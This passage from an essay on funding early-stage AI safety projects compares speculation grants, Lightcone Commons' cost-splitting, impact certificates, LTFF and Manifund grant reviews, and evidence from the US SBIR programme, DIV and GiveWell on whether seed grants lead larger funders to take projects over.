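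The commenter thought this would be useful if small funders were faster and did more good per dollar. The second condition is essential. If the small fund's next grant does 1.5 times as much good per dollar as Coefficient Giving's, moving $50,000 back to the small fund adds as much good as Coefficient Giving would do with $25,000, but if it does half as much, the transfer loses that amount.

The main objection to speculation grants is that they reward grantors for agreeing with the next panel. A $50,000 grant costs the grantor's budget $5,000 on average if the project has a 90 per cent chance of winning support in the main round, and $45,000 if it is a strange project with a 10 per cent chance. A grantor who wants to keep the budget intact would need to think the strange project nine times as valuable to justify funding it. But seed funders exist to support projects like that, while the safe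 project could probably have borrowed money or waited. The fund could reduce this problem by also rewarding grants that the panel considered a good gamble but would not expand.

Grantees also depend on the fund not changing its rules. Habryka told Chen that in 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund blocked speculation grants to all advocacy organisations, after about 25 of them had been led to expect money. He guessed this held up between $3 million and $10 million. He was preparing to launch a competing platform, so he had a reason to stress the fund's faults, but he said this decision pushed him to start it.

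### Splitting the cost

Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons, opens a version of the S-process to more donors. Each funder ranks what it wants to support, which can include evaluators it trusts as well as particular projects. When several funders want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round.

For example, suppose funder A is giving $3 million and funder B is giving $1 million. A wants a project to receive $100,000 and B wants it to receive $150,000. They share the first $100,000, with A paying $75,000 and B paying $25,000. B then pays the remaining $50,000 alone because only B thinks it worthwhile. Each funder spends $75,000 in total.

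This removes much of the reason to wait. Previously, a funder who moved first might have had to pay the full amount. Now funders can see one another's choices and revise their own before committing any money. Once they all agree on the result, each has two months to pay, and the platform bars those who miss the deadline from future rounds.

A funder can still gain by hiding its interest. If A leaves the project off its list, B pays the full $150,000 and A has $75,000 more for other things. The other funders may notice if A has praised the project before, but they cannot prove that A hasn't changed its mind. The rule also applies only to funders that take part. Coefficient Giving is far larger than the other funders, and if it decides on a grant through its own staff, funders on the platform still have the same reason to leave that project to it.

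Dividing costs by budget ignores how much each funder benefits. A donor who gives $3 million and barely prefers the project to its next choice pays three times as much for it as an enthusiast who gives $1 million. Lightcone Commons calls the method imperfect but "good enough" and very flexible. Dividing costs by benefit would require asking funders how much they wanted each project, which would give them an even stronger reason to understate their interest.

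Donors can give chosen people a budget for immediate grants to projects that cannot wait three months for the next round. The next round repays these grants as in the speculation example. Lightcone Commons also encourages donors to repay part of a grant that narrowly missed approval, which makes unusual choices somewhat less costly. Unlike the Survival and Flourishing Fund, it doesn't normally require applicants to win an early grant before evaluators consider them on equal terms, and it doesn't ask evaluators to look at every application.

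In the launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka promised that nobody would be able to veto a recommendation. This protects projects that one powerful funder dislikes, but it also means that one funder's mistake can start a harmful project. Jeff Kaufman warned of this risk with many independent funders. The platform takes a 3 per cent fee, and evaluators get another 2 per cent of the money they direct, so an evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000. This pays for careful work but gives evaluators a reason to tell wealthy donors what they want to hear.

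According to the launch post, the first round was expected to make about $20 million in grants. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were among the largest funders, and LTFF was due to contribute about $2 million. Recommendations were due in late October 2026, and by mid-November Lightcone Commons had announced that it had settled the grants and published a report on them. If donors paid for projects they had previously left to others, or founders got money sooner than before, that would be evidence that the platform has reduced funder chicken. A list of grants cannot show this by itself, because some of the same donors already shared costs through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

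### Impact certificates

Speculation grants repay an early funder when a later panel likes a project's prospects, whereas impact certificates are meant to pay for results. A project's founder issues a certificate that represents the credit for whatever good the project does, and sells part of it to an early funder to pay for the work. Once the results are known, a foundation or other donor decides how much good the project did and buys the certificate. The early funder can then spend the proceeds on new projects.

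Suppose an investor spends $1 million to buy half of each certificate in 20 projects, at $50,000 per project. Eighteen projects achieve nothing. A foundation judges that the other two did a lot of good and pays $1.5 million for each full certificate. The investor and the founders split this equally, so the investor receives $1.5 million in total and can now back 30 projects, while the two founders receive $750,000 each. If only one project had succeeded, the investor would have lost $250,000.

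In 2015, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, who later became well known for AI safety work, bought certificates for finished projects on a small scale. Manifund wants to bring such markets to AI safety. Chen told Habryka that his ideal funding system would look more like certificates or venture capital than like the S-process. Habryka saw some merit in this but worried that donors would have to accept too many unfamiliar ideas at once.

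The main difficulty is finding the final buyer. Paying for a project after it has succeeded cannot change what happened, and the foundation could spend the same money on new work. In the example, the investor breaks even only if the foundation pays $1 million for a certificate in a project that cost $50,000, because the price also has to cover the investor's failed projects. A foundation might well refuse, and an investor who foresees this will not fund the projects. The $7.6 million needed to buy out Manifund's imagined stake in Timaeus could instead have paid for more than 170 grants of the size LTFF typically made.

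A foundation could solve this by promising in advance to buy certificates and building a reputation for paying fairly. It would still have to price results that may be as disputed as those of the paperclip game. Shareholders don't need to settle such disputes because they can sell to anyone who expects future profits, but the holder of an impact certificate can sell only to someone willing to pay for good already done, or to a speculator who expects such a buyer to appear.

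Certificates can also encourage dangerous projects. Suppose a project costs $50,000 and has an even chance of doing $2 million worth of good or $3 million worth of harm. On average it does $500,000 worth of harm, so nobody should fund it. But a buyer might pay $2 million for the certificate if the project succeeds, and the certificate is worthless if it fails. An investor who bought the whole certificate for $50,000 could therefore expect to receive $1 million on average. Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt made this objection to impact markets in 2022. A buyer could reward only projects that were a good idea when they started, but it would then have to work out what a sensible person would have expected at the time. Grantmakers already find it hard to judge what to expect from a project when they have the proposal in front of them.

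## How often early grants lead to scaled projects

To judge a seed fund by its results, a donor would want to know how many of its projects larger funders took over, and how many they would have taken over anyway. AI safety's public records include neither figure. They give a rough idea of how many grantees did what the fund had hoped, and they cover a few projects over several years. Some programmes in other fields have measured much more.

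### LTFF's early grantees

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere checked the outcomes of 23 grants from LTFF's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. He briefly searched Google and two online forums for each one, then judged how the project had gone compared with what one might have expected. He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

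| Outcome | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48 per cent), accounting for 41 per cent of the money, did at least as well as expected. Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent. He found it disappointing at first, but thought it might mean that LTFF was taking about the right amount of risk.

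The success rate was 48 per cent if all six grants with very little information failed, and 74 per cent if they all succeeded. Sempere was initially inclined to count a lack of information as failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that a few of the quiet grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Sempere published only two of his assessments because he did not want to embarrass people who had taken a reasonable risk, so outsiders cannot check the rest. Ozzie Gooen, who suggested the study, had received $70,000 in the April 2019 round, and it is unclear whether his grant was among the five Sempere left out. Commenters pointed out that LTFF had changed a good deal by 2021.

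The bigger limitation for Zhang's theory is that Sempere judged each project against what was expected of it. A student who completed a planned period of self-study would count as a success, even though there was nothing for a larger funder to take over. A project could also fall short of expectations and still attract foundation funding.

He observed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to have done significantly better. People may often start something unpaid, show that they can do it, and only then find a funder. In that case, some of the evidence a seed grant is supposed to produce already exists before the grant is made. A fund that relied on this evidence could choose grantees better, but it would turn away people who can't afford to work unpaid.

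### The April 2019 round

LTFF's managers recommended $923,150 in grants in the April 2019 round. According to Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), the fund eventually paid $875,150 to 21 grantees, and private donors paid the remaining $48,000 for two other projects. The Centre for Effective Altruism had ruled one of them outside the fund's scope, and the donor for the other acted before the Centre had decided. The managers had publicly backed both projects, so an ordinary rejected applicant would have had a harder time finding donors. Still, both went ahead without LTFF's money, so the other 21 may not have depended on it either.

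Ought, a nonprofit that tried to apply ideas from AI alignment to practical tools, received $50,000. It already got almost all its money from two other sources, and LTFF wanted to help it find more. In the previous round, LTFF's managers had written that hiring limited Ought more than funding did, and that they were making a small grant partly to show what sort of organisation they might support in future. Ought's main funders had supported it before LTFF did, so they did not take over a project that LTFF had discovered. The round also gave $150,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and $50,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety research groups. Together, these three organisations received 29 per cent of the round's money.

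Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI alignment, received $39,000 from LTFF. His videos had been averaging about 20,000 views, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at about 7 cents a view if Miles received one such grant a year. Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, so LTFF did not deserve all the credit. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but said its value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or wider social change, which he could not measure.

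Another $50,000 went to Vyacheslav Matyuhin for Kocherga, a meeting place in Moscow for people interested in effective altruism and clearer thinking. Matyuhin told Sempere that the grant had kept Kocherga open until 2020, after which it supported itself. By 2021 it was running 8 to 12 online events a week. Sempere judged the grant to be as successful as expected. Kocherga didn't need a larger funder because it could earn money from its events and courses.

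AI Safety Camp, which received $25,000, needed a larger funder. It built a long record, but in January 2024, almost five years after this grant, its organisers were still warning that they had no money for another camp.

The forecasting website Metaculus comes closest to fitting the theory. LTFF gave it $70,000 to expand, and in 2022 Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million. But Metaculus already had about 10,000 registered users and more than 120,000 predictions when it applied to LTFF, so a large funder could easily have noticed it without the earlier grant.

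We can't tell from these five projects how often takeovers happen, since LTFF made many other grants in the same round. A simple count would also depend heavily on how we define success. Kocherga would count as a failure because no one took it over. Ought might count as a success because it had large funders, even though they came before LTFF.

### Manifund's review of its own grants

Manifund has reviewed its regranting in a similar way. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Jesse Richardson, who had recently joined Manifund, picked three favourite grants and three that seemed a poor fit for the programme. His favourites were the first grants to Timaeus, the support for ChinaTalk, and Gavin Leech's survey of AI safety research. He called the review his "low-confidence, hot takes".

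| Poor fit | Amount | Richardson's main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, for a new test of AI models | $200,000 | Epoch already had large funders, and the plan was confidential |
| Center for AI Safety, for the website now called AI Frontiers | $250,000 | The regrantor led the organisation and was advising the project |
| SaferAI, for general support | $100,000 | It had other funders and might be growing too fast for its leaders |

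These three grants total $550,000, almost three times what regrantors gave the three favourites. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, noticed that the poor fits tended to be large grants by a single, very busy regrantor to established organisations. He compared them to topping up a company that professional investors have already backed. He stressed that the organisations might be excellent, and that the question was whether regranting had added anything.

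Two regrantors defended their choices. Dan Hendrycks, who made the grant to his own organisation, said that AI Frontiers was only a couple of weeks old and that his earlier grant for the WMDP benchmark would be a fairer test. Adam Gleave argued that SaferAI was one of very few policy groups to have gained any influence in the European Union, and that it had fewer other sources of funding because it could not take Open Philanthropy's money. That is a good argument for a small fund to support SaferAI, but it also means that the largest funder could not take the project over.

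The Epoch grant shows why later funding is a misleading measure of an early grant's success. Coefficient Giving has since recommended $68 million for Epoch, so a count of regrants followed by much larger grants would treat this one as a success. But Richardson rated it a poor fit because Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund were already supporting Epoch when the regrantor made the grant. He also worried that better tests could help companies train more capable models, in which case the grant would be harmful.

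Six hand-picked grants can't show how the whole programme has done. Manifund's public list covers all 331 grants, with their dates, amounts and often the regrantor's reasons. For the largest projects, it also gives the total raised through Manifund's website, but not what they raised from other funders.

### The missing comparison

None of these records gives the share of seed-funded projects that larger funders later took over. Someone could estimate it by looking up every LTFF and Manifund grantee in the larger funders' databases, though private grants would leave gaps. Finding out what would have happened without the seed grants would be harder.

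Measuring the effect of early grants requires comparing grantees with similar applicants who were turned down. Using all rejected applicants would make a fund look more effective than it was, because a competent fund rejects the weakest proposals, which would struggle with or without a grant. The most useful comparison is with applicants who nearly succeeded. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was in a good position to make this comparison. Its managers voted on applications and turned down most of them even in its busiest year, so many applicants must have fallen just short. If the fund kept records of those votes, a researcher could still track what happened to both groups.

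A fund could also create the comparison deliberately. When it has ten applicants of about the same quality and money for only five, it could draw lots. The rejected applicants would be no worse off on average than under a normal decision, and the funded and rejected groups would initially differ only by chance.

### Grants to small energy companies

The US Department of Energy's way of choosing grantees under the Small Business Innovation Research programme was close to a lottery. Companies compete for a first-stage award to show that an idea can work. The award covers about nine months and was worth up to $150,000 in 2013. Winners can then apply for a second-stage award of up to $1 million over two years. The government takes no shares in the companies.

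Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, used the department's confidential rankings to compare winners with losers. Each competition had 11 applicants and 1.7 awards on average. Officials ranked the applicants without knowing how many would win, because a separate office decided that later, largely according to the budget. If there was money for two awards, the company ranked second won and the company ranked third got nothing, though the official who ranked them may have seen little difference between them.

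Sabrina Howell used a regression discontinuity design. She compared companies just above the cut-off for an award with companies just below it, across many competitions, while allowing for the effect of rank. If the two groups were alike beforehand, any jump in later results at the cut-off comes from the award.

*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), an early version of the study, found that a first-stage award raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell 2019), a report for the department, covered more than 4,500 companies that applied between 1995 and 2013 and added results on their growth. This table gives more weight to patents that later patents cite.

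| Outcome | First-stage award | Second-stage award |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of later venture capital | From 10% to 19% | No measurable effect |
| Patents | Up about 250% | About doubled, but with weaker evidence |
| Employees | Up 19% | No clear effect |
| Payroll | Up 29% | No clear effect |
| Revenue | Up 15% | No clear effect |

Raising venture capital is the outcome in this study closest to a larger funder taking over a project. Out of 100 companies that won a first-stage award, about 19 went on to raise it, but 10 would have done so anyway. Counting all 19 as results of the award would roughly double its apparent effect. The share that would have succeeded anyway, called c in "The expected value of a small early grant", was 53 per cent, close to the 50 per cent in that section's invented example. At $150,000 an award, the government paid about $1.7 million for each additional company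 that found investors.

These figures apply to companies near the cut-off. The top-ranked companies may have been more likely to find investors on their own, in which case the awards made less difference to them.

The first-stage award helped young and small companies most, and its effect on patents fell by about 20 per cent for each award a company had already won. This result favours funds that specialise in first grants over funds that keep renewing them.

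The second-stage results are harder to interpret. Each competition had few second-stage applicants, so Howell could only compare winners and losers without allowing for rank. The winners were probably stronger companies to begin with, so this comparison should overstate the benefit of the larger award, yet it still showed little benefit. But the government's scale-up money went to a weaker group, because private investors had already taken over funding many of the best companies. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, where Howell summarises her research, reports that almost 40 per cent of first-stage winners never applied for the second stage, and that a disproportionate number of these had venture capital. The rules discouraged them from applying, since a company could not change its business strategy or be more than half owned by investors.

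The first-stage award seems to have attracted investors because it paid for work that companies could not otherwise afford, and that work gave investors something to inspect. Howell concluded that investors were probably not drawn by the award as a sign that government experts rated the company highly.

With John Van Reenen and other colleagues, Howell later studied the US Air Force's version of the programme. The Air Force had traditionally asked for solutions to narrowly defined problems, such as replacing a type of aircraft paint. After 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force needed. Winning an open competition made a company more likely to have its technology adopted by the military and to raise venture capital later, while winning a traditional one had no measurable effect on either. Part of the difference came from the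 newer companies that the open competitions attracted, but open awards also did better among companies that entered both kinds. This supports the case for small funds that take unsolicited proposals, at a time when Coefficient Giving is putting more effort into identifying gaps and recruiting people to fill them.

The results may not hold everywhere. *Nurturing America's Seed Fund*, an overview in Issues in Science and Technology by people who took part in official reviews of the programme at five agencies, concludes that it works, but differently at each agency.

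Howell's main outcome was fairly common, which gave her another advantage over anyone who wants to study LTFF. A simple comparison needs about 240 companies in each group to detect a rise from 10 to 19 per cent. Larger funders probably take over AI safety projects much less often than that, and telling two low rates apart could require more grants than LTFF ever made (see "The expected value of a small early grant").

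### Development Innovation Ventures

Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), a fund run by the foreign aid agency USAID, followed the seed-funding model more closely and sought social benefit instead of profit. It opened in 2010 and took proposals from anyone with an idea for reducing poverty. It was far more selective than LTFF. By 2022 it had received 11,762 applications and made 252 awards, an award rate of about 2 per cent (USAID, 2022).

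DIV gave money in stages, with up to $100,000 for a pilot, up to $1 million for a rigorous test, and up to $15 million for an expansion. *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics* (Kremer, 2023) presents results for DIV's first 43 awards, which went to 41 projects between 2010 and 2012. Michael Kremer co-founded DIV.

| Stage | Awards | Total value | Share that reached over a million people | People reached per dollar |
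|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 24 | $2.4 million | 17% | 8.3 |
| Test | 18 | $9.6 million | 25% | 8.1 |
| Expansion | 1 | $7.4 million | 100% | 0.3 |

Kremer's slides give 3.3 people per dollar for the single expansion award, but 2.2 million people for $7.4 million is 0.3 people per dollar. One award is little evidence either way, so the comparison between pilots and tests is more useful. Pilots were somewhat less likely than tests to reach a million people, though the difference could easily be chance, and they reached about as many people per dollar.

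Nine of the 41 DIV projects reached more than a million people, a far higher rate than most seed funders would expect. By May 2020 DIV's early projects had reached about 99 million people in total. Only two of the 41 received both a pilot award and a test award from DIV in this period, so most of the growth must have relied on other money. For example, DIV provided only 5 per cent of the investment in developing a programme that sells cheap reading glasses.

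Kremer and his co-authors also estimated the projects' benefits, because the number of people reached doesn't measure how much they were helped. They had good enough data for five of the nine large projects: the glasses, road safety stickers, water treatment dispensers, digital attendance monitoring and software for community health workers. For each, they multiplied the number of people reached by the net benefit per person, then credited DIV with a share equal to its share of the investment in developing the idea.

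For example, a trial had found that the glasses made tea pickers 22 per cent more productive. Kremer's team cautiously assumed half that gain for the 6.8 million pairs distributed in 43 countries. DIV's 5 per cent share of the benefits was $31.8 million, on an investment of $430,000. The road safety stickers, which encouraged minibus passengers in Kenya to speak up about dangerous driving, had reduced accidents by 25 per cent in a trial. DIV's share of the benefits was $2.6 million, on an investment of $207,000.

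Together, the five projects had produced $281 million in benefits by 2019. The whole portfolio cost $16 million, including administration, so it returned at least $17 for each dollar, even if the other 36 projects achieved nothing. Three of the 41 projects produced 88 per cent of these benefits, and the glasses and stickers produced the other 12 per cent. Duflo and Kremer (2023) compare this pattern to venture capital, where a few companies earn most of the profit.

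The $17 figure is a lower limit only in that it leaves out benefits nobody could measure. It also assumes that DIV deserves credit in proportion to what it paid. Kremer acknowledges in his slides that this avoids counting the same benefit twice but "does not get at counterfactual". If other donors would have paid for the same pilots, the true return was lower. But even if 90 per cent of the credited benefits would have happened without DIV, it would still have produced $28 million worth of benefits for $16 million.

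Kremer also had a disclosed stake in the result, as he was DIV's scientific director and had helped develop some of the projects. The estimate has since risen from $5 to $17 per dollar, after the team updated its data and counted more kinds of benefit, according to Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)*. DIV Fund now claims $39 on its website, in *Testing bright ideas*, but does not explain the calculation. Global Innovation Fund's *Social Rate of Return* (2023) applies the same method to that fund's own portfolio and reports at least $5 per dollar, with the measured benefits coming from five of its 38 projects.

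In *Which Development Innovations Scale?*, Kremer and Thomas found that a project was more likely to reach a million people if it cost little per person, used an existing distribution network, and built on rigorous evaluations. They suggest that competitors can easily copy cheap ideas like these, so investors expect little profit from them and leave cost-effective projects for social funders to find.

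Despite this, Devex's *New fund revives USAID's 'discovery engine' outside of government* reports that DIV closed in early 2025, after the Trump administration ordered its funder, USAID, to stop work. In February 2026 its former leaders relaunched it as an independent nonprofit, the DIV Fund, with $48 million from two private donors, as Fortune (2026) reported. According to DIV Fund's *New $48M Fund Launches to Advance Cost-Effective Global Development Solutions*, the first $20 million was emergency money for projects that had lost their USAID grants. The other $28 million is to last four years.

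DIV Fund's *One of America's best foreign aid programs is back from the dead* (2026) excerpts a Vox article that mentions a $45 million grant from Coefficient Giving, one of the donors. But Open Philanthropy had already promised USAID's programme the same amount by early 2023, according to Cheney's *How USAID's Development Innovation Ventures plans to spend $45M* (2023), so it is unclear how much of this is new money.

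As with Resolution, philanthropy took over from a government. *Test Bright Ideas Scale What Works*, from the new DIV Fund, limits expansion grants to $1.5 million, a tenth of USAID's limit, so successful pilots will depend even more on finding other funders to pay for their growth.

### Two early grants by GiveWell

GiveWell has also tried to create new candidates for its top charities list through incubation grants that Good Ventures paid for. Two of these grants had very different outcomes.

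New Incentives gives small cash payments to caregivers in northern Nigeria who bring infants for routine vaccinations. When GiveWell began supporting it in 2014, it ran a programme for pregnant women with HIV. It later switched to vaccination, and GiveWell helped arrange a large trial that randomly assigned the programme to some areas and compared them with the rest. The trial found a large increase in vaccination. In November 2020 GiveWell made New Incentives a top charity, which made much larger donations possible.

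No Lean Season, a programme of the nonprofit Evidence Action, offered poor families in rural Bangladesh a small sum so that someone could travel to find work in the hungry months before the rice harvest. In smaller trials, more people had travelled and their families had eaten better. GiveWell made it a top charity in November 2017. Results from a larger trial then showed no clear effect on how many people left to find work. Evidence Action, which had also had trouble with a local partner organisation, closed the programme in 2019.

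A researcher counting takeovers in early 2018 would have recorded No Lean Season as a success, while New Incentives was still waiting for its trial results. Three years later, the researcher would have counted New Incentives as a success instead of No Lean Season. In each case, the outcome was decided by a large trial that cost far more than a seed grant.

### What transfers to AI safety

Howell's main result, that a first grant can matter a great deal to a young organisation short of money, probably carries over to AI safety, because an unknown safety researcher is at least as short of money as a new energy company. The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. The companies she studied could approach many competing investors, while most AI safety projects have only a handful of large funders, so fewer good pilots would find follow-on funding. The poor results for second-stage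 awards may not carry over, since they arose partly because the best companies left for venture capital, which is rarely an option for a research nonprofit.

DIV's experience is most relevant to projects that others can adopt cheaply. A software library or a set of test questions costs almost nothing to copy, and AI companies can add it to their existing work. Its makers can count users, as DIV counted pairs of glasses. But DIV also had trials showing what glasses did for the people who wore them, and nobody has measured how much safer a given safety test makes an AI model. Even counting users is difficult for theoretical research.

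Funders usually have to rely on expert opinion instead. In LTFF's April 2019 round, one manager recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers, partly because he learned a lot whenever he talked to them. Researchers at MIRI were to assess the quality of the three researchers' work. MIRI also received a grant in that round, and one of its researchers had already recommended one of the three. These people may well have been the best judges available, but if a larger funder had later made a grant on the same experts' advice, the grant would have shown mainly that they still held the same opinion.

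Reputation may also matter more in AI safety than it did in Howell's study. A venture capital firm can test a working prototype, but a funder that cannot judge a new branch of mathematics has more reason to consider who supported it before. Jesse Hoogland believes that this kind of reputation helped Timaeus. If he is right, a seed grant can make larger funders more likely to take over a project even when it produces no new evidence about the research.

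Takeovers still have some value as a measure, because a large funder usually looks more closely than a small one and may consult different people or have more results to examine. But No Lean Season also had good early results and the approval of a careful evaluator, and only a larger trial revealed the problem. A safety research programme with the same hidden weakness could keep its funding for years, because no one yet knows how to run the equivalent trial.
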